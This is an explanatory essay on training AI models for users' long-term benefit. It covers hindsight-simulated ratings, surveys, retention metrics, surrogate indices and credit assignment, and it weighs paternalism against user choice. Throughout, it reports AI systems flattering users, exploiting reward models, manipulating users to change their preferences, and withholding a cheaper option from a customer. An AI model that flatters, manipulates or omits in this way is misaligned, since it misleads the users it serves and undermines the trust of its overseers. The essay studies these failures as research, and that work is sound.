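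Most of these experiments use questions with a correct answer, so they provide good evidence that models can become too contrary but much weaker evidence that they become too cold. Anthropic recorded a slight increase in "wet blanket" replies in Claude Sonnet 5, which are closer to coldness. Developers could test for coldness by having the model respond to users who need comfort and counting unnecessary challenges, just as existing tests count unjustified agreement.

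### When the pleasure produces the benefit

Knowing the user's situation doesn't help if the developer overlooks how a reply produces its effects. A reply can help a person later because it was pleasant. Comfort may let the widow sleep, which may help her cope the next day. Wenzel and colleagues note that enjoyable breaks can refresh people for work, although their study did not measure this.

Suppose a student may give up after any tutoring session. A dull drill teaches her 3 units per session and leaves a 60% chance that she comes back, while a livelier lesson teaches 2 units and leaves a 90% chance. Over the whole course, the drill teaches an average of 3/(1 − 0.6), or 7.5 units, and the livelier lesson teaches 2/(1 − 0.9), or 20 units.

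A developer who defined later benefit as what the student learned in one session would score the drill higher. If he then worried about flattery and reduced the weight on enjoyment, the tutor would use the drill even more often. He could correct this error by measuring what she knows at the end of the course, which includes the effect of enjoyment on whether she keeps studying, but not by getting better information about her. The weight on immediate approval would then need to cover only enjoyment for its own sake.

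Dividing a reply into substance and tone causes the same problem. A judge might rate the arithmetic in a reply about a business plan by its later benefit and the friendliness of the wording by immediate approval. But if a harsh tone makes the woman with the craft-box plan stop reading, she gets no benefit from the arithmetic. The judge should rate the benefit of the whole reply, taking into account how likely she is to absorb it.

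Counting the student's return visits would not be enough, though, because flattery can also bring people back.

### When the goal itself changes

Even if a developer knows a user's goals and measures the effects correctly, the user's goals may have changed by the time the results arrive. Vosgerau and colleagues give the example of a dieter who decides that losing weight is no longer important. They therefore define failure by the regret a person expects when choosing, not the regret she feels later.

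A developer who relies on later ratings has to decide how long to wait before collecting them. In Keinan and Kivetz's figures, people regretted choosing pleasure slightly more than choosing work when the choice was from the previous week, but regretted choosing work much more when it was at least five years old. Ratings collected after a week would therefore slightly favour an assistant that kept people working, while ratings collected after five years would strongly favour one that let them go out. Neither date is obviously right, because someone looking back after five years has a broader view of her life but may have forgotten how much she needed the money.

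Vosgerau and colleagues point out that philosophers disagree about which of a person's conflicting preferences is the true one. Bentham would favour whichever yields more pleasure in total. Robert Nozick favoured the preference that the person holds most of the time, and Jon Elster favoured the one that can lead the person to plan ahead to restrain the other. These tests can give different answers for someone who spends her twenties working toward a goal and abandons it at thirty.

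An assistant that remembers a user's goals can make this worse. Suppose a student tells it in September to keep her working toward medical school, and in March asks for help applying to train as a carpenter. If she is only discouraged by a bad exam, reminding her of September's plan may help. If she has changed her mind, the reminder pushes her toward a career she no longer wants. Both cases look the same in a single conversation, because in each she asks for something that conflicts with her stated goal.

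Waiting can help distinguish a temptation, which usually passes, from a changed goal, which tends to last. The assistant could ask the user again a few weeks later, when the exam is no longer on her mind. It would need to ask neutrally, because a question that assumes she still wants to be a doctor could influence her answer.

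## Training signals that reach further into the future

An ordinary preference label records only how a reply looked when it arrived, but asking the user a few weeks later can show how the advice turned out. Developers could bring later results into training by showing judges what happened after a reply before they rate it. They could also survey users, count return visits, predict long-term outcomes from early measurements, or score whole conversations. These signals contain information that a thumbs-up lacks, but a policy can learn to exploit them too.

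### Ratings given after the outcome

Waiting a year to learn whether advice was good is slow, and letting people act on bad advice in order to label it would be unethical. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, simulated the outcomes instead. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, works as follows in an online shop:

1. An assistant talks to a customer about three products, such as televisions. The assistant can see a list of their features, but the customer can't.
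2. The customer decides which product to buy, if any.
3. A simulator, or "world model", works out what happens next. The customer might discover that her new television lacks the 8K resolution she needed.
4. A judge who knows the outcome compares this episode with another and picks the better service.
5. The developer trains on these preference labels as usual, either with a reward model or by direct preference optimisation.

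During training, a language model served as the customer, the simulator and the judge. Liang and colleagues checked its judgements by having 30 people compare two shops in each of ten scenarios, and the majority agreed with the model in all ten.

The method depends on a distinction between two ways of valuing a reply:

foresight value = sum over possible situations of (the user's belief that the situation is real × the benefit that would follow)

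hindsight value = sum over possible situations of (the simulator's probability for the situation × the benefit that would follow)

Flattery can raise the foresight value by changing what the user believes, but it can't change the simulator's probabilities, because the simulator estimates the state of the world without access to the conversation.

Suppose the woman with the craft-box plan has a 10% chance of success, and would gain 10 units if the business succeeded and lose 6 if it failed. Testing the idea before she resigns is worth 1 unit.

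| Reply | Her estimate of success | What she does | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 10% | Tests the idea | 1 | 1 |
| Praise | 80% | Resigns | 6.8 | −4.4 |
| Stronger praise | 100% | Resigns | 10 | −4.4 |

Stronger praise raises the foresight value but not the hindsight value, so giving the user false hope doesn't improve the policy's score. The policy can improve its score only by leading her to a better decision.

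The simulator still has to be reasonably accurate. If it overestimates how often small businesses succeed, training will favour replies that persuade people to start them. In the shopping task, a much smaller and less accurate simulator worked almost as well as the large one. Average benefit to the simulated customers, on a scale from −1 to 1, was −0.71 after training on immediate ratings, 0.18 with the large simulator and 0.12 with the small one. But predicting whether a television has a listed feature is far easier than predicting how a career change will go.

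Liang and colleagues then tested the trained assistants on 200 people across ten shopping scenarios. Participants asked about products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirements, everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
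|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

True utility is −1 if the user buys a product that fails the requirement, 0 if they buy nothing, and the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid if they buy a suitable product. The two assistants received almost identical immediate ratings, so a developer who looked only at those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the assistant that helped people more.

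This is good evidence that knowing the outcome improves labels, but the outcomes arrived within minutes. The median participant finished the whole study in 4 minutes and 54 seconds. The researchers also gave participants their shopping requirements, so participants didn't have to work out what they wanted or live with the product.

Liang and colleagues prove that a rational judge's choices approach those of a judge with unlimited hindsight as the simulated period gets longer. The length needed depends on how much happens later. Suppose each day is worth between 0 and 1 unit and the discount factor γ is 0.99 per day, so the whole future is worth at most 100 units. A judge who sees the first 30 days could still be missing up to 73 units, and one who sees a year up to 2.5. Simulation makes long periods practical, since a computer can produce a story about next year as quickly as one about this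 afternoon.

Judges can also know too little about what else could have happened. In one experiment, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The assistant trained on hindsight ratings recommended a $950 model as the only suitable one, although it knew of another for $770. The customer got the racks she wanted and never found out that she had overpaid by $180. Liang and colleagues had told the judge only about the product she bought, which they call partial hindsight. Showing judges the alternatives would expose such omissions when a shop sells three dishwashers, but nobody can list everything that the woman who started a business might have done instead.

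### Asking users directly

Video and social media platforms already train on survey answers. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, that asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" on about 0.5% of video views. Fewer than 2% of these questions are answered, so the platform collects at most one answer per 10,000 views, while almost every view produces data on watch time.

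If a model trained on watch times and answers together, the watch times would swamp the answers. Li and colleagues trained a small, separate set of parameters on the answers, then used a form of direct preference optimisation to align the main ranking with the answers. In live tests this improved measures of satisfaction, and Kuaishou adopted the system.

These answers are still a form of immediate approval. The question appears while the video is playing, and Li and colleagues chose it to capture the viewer's experience at that moment. They checked its validity by showing that satisfied viewers also watched and interacted more. That suggests viewers understood the question, but the survey is most useful where its answers disagree with behaviour.

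*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) draws on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. Five of the seven already used surveys about individual posts or videos. Few people answer these surveys, so a platform fits a model that predicts how everyone else would have answered and adds the prediction to its ranking score. One platform reported that its predictions typically correlated with real answers at about 0.2, explaining about 4% of the variation.

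Weak predictions can still be useful when averaged over millions of posts. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to "Is this post worth your time?" to its ranking of political content, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. The predictor's mistakes would matter more in training a chatbot, because a feed only ranks existing posts, while a chatbot can learn to write whatever text gets the highest predicted answer, including text that scores well only because the predictor is wrong.

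The wording of survey questions also matters. Workshop participants had often found that users answered very differently when asked whether a post made them angry than when asked whether it would make people angry. On five-point scales, users rarely gave anything below a 4. If users rate advice the same way, a developer who asks "Was this advice helpful?" could have trouble telling adequate advice from excellent advice.

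Platforms can also ask people about their lives in general, which comes closer to measuring long-term wellbeing, but ranking changes barely affect the answers. Cunningham and colleagues report that even large changes usually shift broad measures such as wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a major change to its feed and found no difference in general wellbeing between people who had the change and a group that had gone six months without it.

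A developer would need about 6,300 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations at the usual 5% significance threshold. The developer could then tell which of two versions was better, but not which replies made it better. Training a reward model takes thousands of labels, so a developer can't get them all this way.

Narrower questions give clearer results. When Instagram hid the number of likes on posts, 2% fewer people reported comparing themselves unfavourably with others, while general wellbeing did not change. Developers of a chat assistant might learn more by asking a user whether she has spoken to the sister she quarrelled with than by asking how satisfied she is with life. Cunningham and colleagues also note that a 1% change overall might be a 10% change for a tenth of users.

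### What return visits reward

Retention, or whether people keep using a product, takes longer to measure than a click but needs no survey. Training on retention can correct some of the worst effects of training on clicks. YouTube once lowered the ranking of videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Cunningham and colleagues report that watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of users without the change.

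Facebook ran a similar experiment in reverse by removing some quality measures, such as penalties for clickbait, from the feeds of a random group of users. After a month these users were more active and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. In both cases low-quality content attracted people at first and later put them off, so the longer measurement was the better guide.

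People return to a product because it is good, but also, as *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) notes, out of habit, compulsion or a lack of alternatives. Denton and colleagues argue that when platforms moved from optimizing for clicks to optimizing for retention, they often failed to reduce harms such as addiction and weaker relationships, and sometimes made them worse.

Suppose someone has to prepare the same kind of budget every week. One assistant teaches her how in three visits, and she then manages alone. Another does each budget for her without explaining anything, so she returns 52 times in a year. A reward for return visits would be much higher for the second assistant. That may be fine if she doesn't want to learn budgeting, but the reward would be the same if she were training as an accountant. It could be higher still for a lonely user who stops seeing friends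 and returns more often.

Retention also rises with engagement more often than the YouTube example suggests. Cunningham and colleagues found strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement increases retention. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users roughly chronological feeds in 2020, those users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over the next three months. A developer who replaced engagement with retention might therefore end up with much the same product.

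Companies have good commercial reasons to optimize for retention. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes an experiment on 24 million Pinterest users in which encouraging people to revisit what they had saved improved retention. It argues that retention typically drives more growth and revenue than short-term interactions do. A company can therefore make retention its goal regardless of what it indicates about users' wellbeing.

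### Predicting outcomes that have not happened yet

A developer who wants to know how users will be doing in a year could measure something next week that predicts it. Statisticians call this measurement a surrogate. An analyst can combine several surrogates into a surrogate index. She first uses past records to learn how the surrogates relate to the long-term outcome. In a new experiment, she then predicts each person's outcome from their surrogates and compares the average predictions for the two groups.

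*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) explains that this estimate is valid under three assumptions. First, the groups in the new experiment must be comparable, which random assignment ensures. Second, once a person's early measurements are known, the version they received must give no further information about their long-term outcome (the surrogacy assumption). Third, the relation between early measurements and the long-term outcome must be the same in the new experiment as in the past records (the comparability assumption).

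In a hypothetical example, past records show that each extra point of calm one week after talking to an assistant is associated with half a point more life satisfaction a year later. A new version of the assistant raises calm by 2 points, so the index predicts a gain of 1 point in life satisfaction. But the new version raises calm by always taking the user's side, which leads people to see less of their friends and lowers their life satisfaction by 1.5 points over the year. The true effect is therefore a loss of half a point. Surrogacy fails here because seeing less of friends affects life satisfaction without affecting calm in the first week.

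Measuring contact with friends as well could fix this error, and combining many early measurements generally makes surrogacy more believable. But job security, for example, may still make people both calmer next week and more satisfied next year, in which case calm predicts satisfaction without causing it. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that hidden causes like this can bias the index even when the whole effect of a change passes through the early measurements. At worst, they produce the "surrogate paradox", in which short-term engagement rises and long-term retention falls.

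Comparability is also a strong assumption for AI systems. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) points out that it requires the same relationship to hold across data that may vary greatly. If earlier assistants calmed people by solving their problems, and a new one calms them by flattery, calm no longer predicts the same later outcomes.

Companies often use a simpler method, the "autosurrogate" described in *Evaluating for the long term* (2026). They take the short-run effect on a metric, possibly multiplied by a conversion factor, as their estimate of the long-run effect. YouTube's change to its handling of trashy videos shows how this can fail. The early effect on watch time was negative and the later one positive, so no positive conversion factor would have correctly predicted the long-run effect. The same is true of Facebook's quality measures.

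Training on a surrogate is riskier than using one to evaluate a finished product. A company comparing two versions only needs the early measurements to predict the long-term outcome for those two. A policy trained to raise the predicted outcome will try many kinds of reply, and training will reinforce any that raise the early measurements, whether or not they improve users' lives over the year. As training raises those measurements, the past records linking them to long-term outcomes become less applicable. A developer would need to keep checking the surrogate against real outcomes, and would have to wait for those outcomes to do so.

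### Finding the reply that mattered

Suppose a developer waits for long-term results and learns that a user who exchanged 200 messages with an assistant over a month now regrets leaving her job. One reply may have persuaded her to leave, several may have contributed, or she may have left only because she couldn't bear her employer. Working out which actions contributed to a later result is called the credit-assignment problem. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) says that a reward at the end shows whether a conversation succeeded but not where it changed course.

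If the developer gives all 200 replies the same low score, training discourages the good ones along with the bad. The errors average out over enough conversations, but for rare replies this takes a lot of data. Anderson and colleagues therefore propose three kinds of signal, which differ in cost.

The easiest signal to collect is a marker that a judge can score on a single reply. Psychology might supply such markers, such as whether the reply helps the user tolerate uncertainty, invites her to see another person's point of view, and supports her emotionally without endorsing her conclusions. For the user who keeps asking about ambiguous romantic signals, a reply that helped her live with not knowing would score higher than "they're probably just busy". Anderson and colleagues stress that researchers would first have to check that the markers predict outcomes that matter.

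Even a valid marker can stop working once training rewards it. A policy might end every reply with "How do you think she sees it?" whether or not the question helps. Baldo and colleagues found related habits in their counselling model, including asking several questions at once and framing questions as a choice between options. They had hoped that training on longer conversations might help, because a reward model given the policy's earlier replies could penalise repetition. They let the policy continue its own conversations with a simulated user and averaged the scores of its replies. The policy still exploited the reward model in some of the same ways.

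Anderson and colleagues' second signal comes from a value model, which reads an unfinished conversation and predicts how things will turn out. A reply after which the prediction rises gets credit, and one after which it falls gets blame. This turns one distant outcome into feedback on every turn, but the value model will sometimes be wrong. Potential-based shaping, a technique that Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999, limits the damage. If Φ is the predicted value of the conversation so far, then

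extra reward for a turn = γ × Φ(after the turn) − Φ(before the turn)

Suppose γ is 1 and Φ is zero once the conversation has ended. If the value model's estimate starts at 0.5, rises to 0.7 after the first reply and falls to 0.4 after the second, the extra rewards are +0.2, −0.3 and, when the conversation ends, −0.4, for a total of −0.5. Every other conversation with the same beginning also gets extra rewards that total −0.5, so these rewards can't change which conversation has the highest total reward, only how quickly training finds it. A flattering reply that the value model overrates gets extra reward at once and loses the same amount later.

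This protection disappears if the developer leaves out the real outcome and rewards the final prediction instead. Shaping also doesn't help the developer choose which outcome to reward, as Anderson and colleagues point out. A company could use it to train very efficiently for return visits.

Researchers have begun to build such systems. *MICA* (2026) trains models for emotional support by estimating the user's emotional state and its distance from a target state. Each reply earns credit for reducing that distance immediately and for reductions later in the conversation. The method did better than two standard training algorithms, with gains of up to 42.5 on the EMPA benchmark. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) estimates how much each turn contributed to a single outcome at the end of the conversation. Its tests covered maths tutoring, document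 writing and medical recommendations. In both approaches the developer decides what counts as success, and a score at the end of a conversation doesn't measure whether somebody felt better a month later.

The user's next message is another training signal, since she may approve a suggestion, reject it or correct a mistake. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* finds that using these reactions helps when they are informative, but not in general. For personal advice, they could be misleading. The woman would probably thank the assistant for its praise, so this method would credit the reply that led to her loss.

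Anderson and colleagues' most labor-intensive signal is a comparison of whole conversations and their outcomes. A judge would prefer a conversation that ended in clarity to one after which the user said she wished she had seen the problem sooner. Replies then don't have to be scored individually. But as *MUSIC* (2025) observes, comparing two long conversations that may differ subtly at many points takes much more time and effort than comparing two replies. The conversations would also usually come from different people, so a judge could credit the advice for a better outcome that was due to an easier problem.

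Anderson and colleagues suggest measuring outcomes by asking consenting users, days or weeks later, how things went. They would use the answers first to evaluate models, and to train them only after checking that the answers are valid. They acknowledge the objection that such data would be sparse, biased and sensitive, and could encourage companies to watch their users more closely. They reply that companies already optimise for engagement and retention, which also affect people's lives, with no such checks. They want the follow-ups to collect as little data as possible.

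Consent and restraint address the privacy objection better than they address the bias. People whose plans failed may ignore a message from the assistant that encouraged them, or may have stopped using it. Denton and colleagues add that many other things happen to users in the meantime, and that long-term evidence generally arrives too late to influence how developers build a model. By the time a year-long study produces a result, the company will often have replaced the model.

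### Satisfying users by changing them

Even with perfect records of later satisfaction, a more basic problem would remain, because a policy can raise satisfaction by changing what the user wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than continued encouragement to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly, feeling no guilt and sincerely pleased with her assistant, although the Alice who made the request would have been horrified.

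Carroll and colleagues model such cases by letting the user's way of judging change. At each step she has a cognitive state, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions and determines how she scores the assistant's actions. Those actions affect her next state. She may score the same action differently in different states, so the developer has to choose which state's scores to use.

In their simplest example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes the first exposure and scores it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later exposure +100. Three exposures therefore total 100, while doing nothing scores 0, so any assistant that plans at least three steps ahead and maximises the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step will convert him.

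| Whose judgement training maximises | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The user's at each moment | Changing her early can make all later scores higher |
| The user's at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| The user's at the start | It can hold her to views she would have outgrown |
| That of the user she would have become without the AI | It gives up on helping her to better preferences, and can still influence her in unwanted ways |
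| Every version of the user, all of whom must prefer the result to having no AI | It may permit nothing but inaction |

Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find flaws in all of them. They consider ordinary RLHF closest to maximising the final judgement, because judges rate a reply after it has had a chance to persuade them. Hindsight ratings have the same weakness. They stop a policy from gaining by misleading users about the facts, but not from gaining by changing what users care about. Neither the analysis nor the study by Liang and colleagues could reveal this problem, because the analysis treats the user's preferences as fixed and participants in the study had to keep the requirement they were given.

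Planning further ahead can give an assistant more reason to change what its user cares about. Suppose a user gives an assistant an average of 1 unit of reward a month as she is, and would give 1.2 if she cared less about her friends. If changing her means losing 6 units of reward, the assistant makes up the loss after 30 months. An assistant that plans one year ahead would therefore leave her as she is, but one that plans five years ahead would change her. More generally, Carroll and colleagues prove that if a permanent change would make the user easier to satisfy on average, an assistant that maximises her moment-by-moment scores over a long enough period will bring the change about.

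Short horizons also have dangers. Clickbait increases a system's reward only when the horizon is too short to include the resulting loss of users' trust, which is partly why YouTube began to explore longer horizons. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence people in harmful ways.

These small invented cases show what behavior would be optimal, but not what training would produce. Training can produce harmful influence in practice, though. Williams and colleagues trained models on simulated users' ratings, and the models learned to manipulate the users who rewarded manipulation. An assistant that remembers months of conversations has far more opportunity to influence its users.

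Forbidding all influence would be a poor solution, because people go to tutors and therapists in order to change. Carroll and colleagues also show that we can't tell good influence from bad by the scores alone. If Bob's story were about something he came to value for good reasons, the influence would look desirable, but the scores could be the same.

Later work has tried to limit influence or classify it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far an assistant may shift someone's preferences, both in total and in a single step, compared with how they would have developed under a baseline system. These limits would rule out a sudden conversion like Bob's. They would also restrict an assistant that helped a gambler lose interest in betting, because they apply to the size of a change whether it is good or bad. Applying them requires an estimate of how the person would have developed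 under the baseline, and *Constructive Alignment* acknowledges that the right baseline depends on culture and stage of life.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites Kanwal and Tran, who argue that alignment should be about regulating how AI influences the way preferences develop, and that there should be more research on how values form over the long term. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) similarly argues that developers have to understand why a preference changed before deciding whether to follow it, because changes that come from careful thought deserve more weight than others.

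Suppose the woman loses her savings and says in a follow-up survey a year later that she has no regrets. Her answer is fair evidence about the advice if she reached that view by thinking it over and talking to friends. But if the assistant spent the year telling her that money was never important to her, her answer is mainly evidence of its influence. A developer couldn't tell which had happened from the survey alone and would also need to look at what the assistant had been telling her.

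## Who sets the weights

Even with good evidence of how advice turned out, a developer has to decide how much weight to give later benefit relative to immediate approval. A developer who trains on thumbs-ups alone has also made this decision, giving later benefit only the weight users already give it when they rate. The weights could instead reflect what a user wanted last week, what the company thinks is good for her, or what the law requires.

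### A weighted sum or a floor

Suppose the assistant can give three replies to the woman with the craft-box plan. The first two, praise and the arithmetic, have the same values as before. The third asks her to interview thirty likely buyers before discussing the plan further, which annoys her but later leaves her much better off. The developer scores each reply by adding its approval to w times its later benefit, where w is a weight.

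| Reply | Approval | Later benefit | Score if w = 0.5 | Score if w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 5 | −6 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Arithmetic | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Interviews first | −2 | 6 | 1 | 1.6 |

Raising w from 0.5 to 0.6 switches the policy from the most flattering reply (praise) to the most demanding one (the interviews). No value of w selects the arithmetic reply, which beats praise only when w is above two-thirds and beats the interviews only when w is below one-half.

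The developer could instead set a floor, and choose the reply with the highest approval among those whose expected later benefit is at least 0. This excludes praise and selects the arithmetic, and it would still do so if more skilful flattery raised the approval for praise from 5 to 20. A weighted sum with w = 1 would then choose praise by a wide margin.

A floor on later benefit ignores differences above it. Suppose a student's approval would be 3 for a full solution and 2 for a hint, and the later benefit would be 0.5 for the solution and 4 for the hint. Both benefits are above the floor, so the student gets the solution because its approval is higher. Adding later benefit to approval with a weight of w = 0.6 would favor the hint, 4.4 to 3.3.

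A developer can combine the two methods, using a floor to prevent harm and weights to choose among the remaining replies. Anderson and colleagues propose something similar. They would train for helpfulness, truthfulness and users' agency as separate targets, and set explicit limits on unjustified agreement and manipulation. The weights would depend on the context and the role the user has chosen for the assistant.

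A floor on average benefit protects people much less than a floor on each reply. If the assistant praised half of the users and sent the other half to do interviews, the average later benefit would be 0 and the average approval 1.5. That would meet the floor and win more approval than giving everyone the arithmetic, but the praised users would each lose 6 units of later benefit. Standard constrained training methods often control only an average, by adjusting a weight until the average reaches the floor. Here the weight w would settle at 7/12, where praise and interviews score the same.

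Applying a floor to each reply requires a good prediction for each one. If the developer's model overestimates the benefit of a harmful reply by enough, the reply passes, and strong optimisation tends to find such errors. The developer could set the floor higher to leave a margin, but this would exclude some harmless replies that people would have enjoyed.

### Choosing between a person's selves

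The woman's far-sighted self has a good claim to set the weights, because she prefers praise only when she can have it immediately, and her later self loses the money. Economists who accept this reasoning often judge outcomes as if people had no present bias, which favours the arithmetic over the praise.

People can be wrong when they plan for themselves. Keinan and Kivetz found that people looking back on old decisions regretted choosing work more than they regretted choosing enjoyment. Someone planning on Monday may also underestimate how much harsh criticism will discourage her on Friday.

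Bernheim and Rangel tried to avoid choosing between selves in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009). By their criterion, one option is clearly better than another if the person sometimes chooses it and never chooses the other when both are available, no matter when or how the choice is presented. The woman chooses praise in the moment but the arithmetic when she decides a day ahead, so the criterion doesn't rank the two.

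The criterion can still rank other replies. If the assistant presented the arithmetic warmly enough, she would choose it over praise both in the moment and a day ahead, so the developer can prefer the warm version without deciding which of her choices to trust when they conflict. When there is no reply she would choose at both times, the criterion does not determine which reply to prefer.

Bernheim and Rangel also allow an analyst to disregard choices that people make because they misunderstand their options. That would exclude a woman's choice if she doesn't know that the business will lose money, but it wouldn't clearly exclude her choice if she knows and wants the praise anyway.

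The economist Robert Sugden goes further in *The Community of Advantage* (2018), rejecting the idea that people's mistakes hide consistent preferences that an expert could recover and act on. He thinks people have an interest in being able to get whatever they turn out to want, so what someone wants on Monday has no special authority over what they want on Friday. An assistant based on this view would offer both encouragement and criticism and let the user choose.

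Sugden's approach avoids ranking the selves, but a developer still has to decide what the assistant does when the user hasn't chosen. The user also has to know what she is choosing. She has used her freedom if she asks for a pep talk and gets one, but if she asks for an assessment and gets flattery that looks like one, she has lost the opportunity to hear an honest opinion.

An assistant's replies also affect people who don't rate them, such as the sister of a user who asks about a quarrel between the two. Anderson and colleagues therefore want training to include limits on harm to others. They also want developers to check whether the assistant affirms some groups of users more than others.

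### The objection from paternalism

A company that trains an assistant to serve people's long-term good has to decide what is good for hundreds of millions of strangers. It knows much less about their lives than they do, and it makes money from them. Users can't see or vote on the weights. Even when the company is right, adults are entitled to run their own lives, including by making mistakes and learning from them. If the company's idea of a good life is mistaken, it would affect the advice that millions receive. Once the company treats users' approval as unreliable, it also has an excuse to ignore their disapproval, which is the most obvious sign that it is wrong.

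OpenAI makes a related argument about society as a whole in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). The company doesn't want models to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, because that would leave it "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

A company can't avoid influencing people, because even training on immediate approval shapes the advice they get. But this doesn't justify any particular set of weights or show that the company should choose them.

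A better reply is that informing someone is different from deciding for her. The woman wants a profitable business, and telling her that she would lose $16 on each subscriber helps her build one. She can still resign. Flattery is hard to defend as respect for her autonomy, because it withholds what she needs to make her own decision. The objection is much stronger against an assistant that refuses to write her resignation letter.

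OpenAI and Anthropic both take a similar position. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, compares the assistant to a conscientious employee. It may politely object to a request that goes against the user's best interests, but it should respect the user's final decision. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, the equivalent document for Claude, gives the example of a user who wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude thinks is wrong. Claude can voice its concerns but should then try to fix the bug as the user asked.

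This distinction helps less when there is no fact to correct. If a widow wants comfort about giving away her husband's clothes, an assistant that challenges her is replacing her idea of how to grieve with someone else's. Even accurate information can become pressure if the assistant repeats it every time she mentions the subject. Anderson and colleagues cite research showing that heavy-handed guidance can provoke resistance, so paternalism may also fail the people it is meant to help.

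### Letting users opt in

Anderson and colleagues hope to avoid paternalism by making the choice voluntary. They argue that companies should offer at least one widely accessible mode that they train and test for long-term wellbeing. Users could choose among three roles:

- A concierge does what the user asks.
- A collaborator thinks the problem through with her.
- A coach challenges her when it matters.

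When the assistant disagrees, it would briefly explain why, citing the evidence or the user's stated goals. She could overrule it, change her goals or switch modes. The assistant would look for patterns across a conversation, such as repeated requests for reassurance, lost sleep, or growing certainty based on weak evidence. It might point out the pattern and ask whether she wants it to take a different role before making stronger suggestions or recommending outside help. Companies would disclose what they optimise each mode for and repeat their wellbeing tests after each major update.

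Anderson and colleagues respond to four opposing views, one of which is that training on general preferences should remain the default because it produces assistants that most people like and can use for many things. They reply that they only want to add a mode, which answers the worry that coders would have to use a moralising assistant. But people also ask the default assistant about their marriages and savings, and those who don't switch modes would still get advice from a model trained to please them.

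Others object that long-term outcomes are too hard to measure and the data too private, an objection that voluntary follow-ups only partly answer.

To address paternalism, Anderson and colleagues rely on choice, explanations and the ability to overrule the assistant. This is a good answer for someone who deliberately chooses a coach. They admit it is incomplete, because defaults and labels can steer people even when the choice is formally free, and they want auditors to examine those too. A company also has to define wellbeing for its wellbeing mode, and users can accept or refuse that definition but not easily change it.

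The last view is that companies can solve the problem with product features and leave training alone. Anderson and colleagues reply that such features would constantly work against a model trained for approval. OpenAI's response to the April 2025 update gives their argument some support, because the company first changed the model's instructions but still restored the previous version. But features such as break reminders can help in ways that better-written replies can't, so companies probably need both product features and changes to training.

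The hardest case for the proposal is the present-biased user who never opts in. A day ahead, the woman values the arithmetic at 0.6 and praise at −0.6. If she is sophisticated, she knows that she will choose praise, so a mode that guarantees the arithmetic is worth 1.2 units to her. She opts in if setting it up takes less than 1.2 units of effort. If she is naive, she expects to choose the arithmetic without the mode, so she sees no value in it. If the company waits to offer the mode until she is about to hear the praise, she declines, because at her valuation then, opting in would leave her 0.4 units worse off.

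People who opt in may therefore be those who need the mode least. The company could ask everyone to choose a role when they sign up, before they are tempted. Many might accept, as most participants in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues did when offered time limits on their apps. The company could also make the wellbeing mode the default and let people opt out, but much of the objection from paternalism would then apply again.

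Opting in also does little if the woman can switch to the concierge on Friday. Delaying the switch by a day would protect her plan. But the delay would be bad for someone who was bereaved that morning and no longer wanted a coach, so even a voluntary commitment needs exceptions.

### What companies aim for and what they measure

OpenAI writes in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), "Our goal isn't to hold your attention, but to help you use it well." It cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people did what they came to do, and it thinks less time in the product is often a good sign. It also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that the product is useful, though habit or flattery can also bring them back.

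In the same statement, OpenAI announced reminders to take a break during long sessions. If many people stop when reminded, this would suggest overuse, as in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT shouldn't answer a question such as "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" but should help the user think it through. This protects the user from a hasty verdict, but someone who has thought about the question for months and wants a frank opinion may find it evasive.

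The October 2025 version of the *Model Spec* forbids the assistant to pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal. It also has the assistant assume, unless there is evidence to the contrary, that users have a weak preference for self-actualisation, kindness, truth and human flourishing. This assumption gives some weight to goals that a user may never have mentioned. In its 2026 account, OpenAI describes a commitment to optimise replies for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site", though the company still has to decide which time is beneficial.

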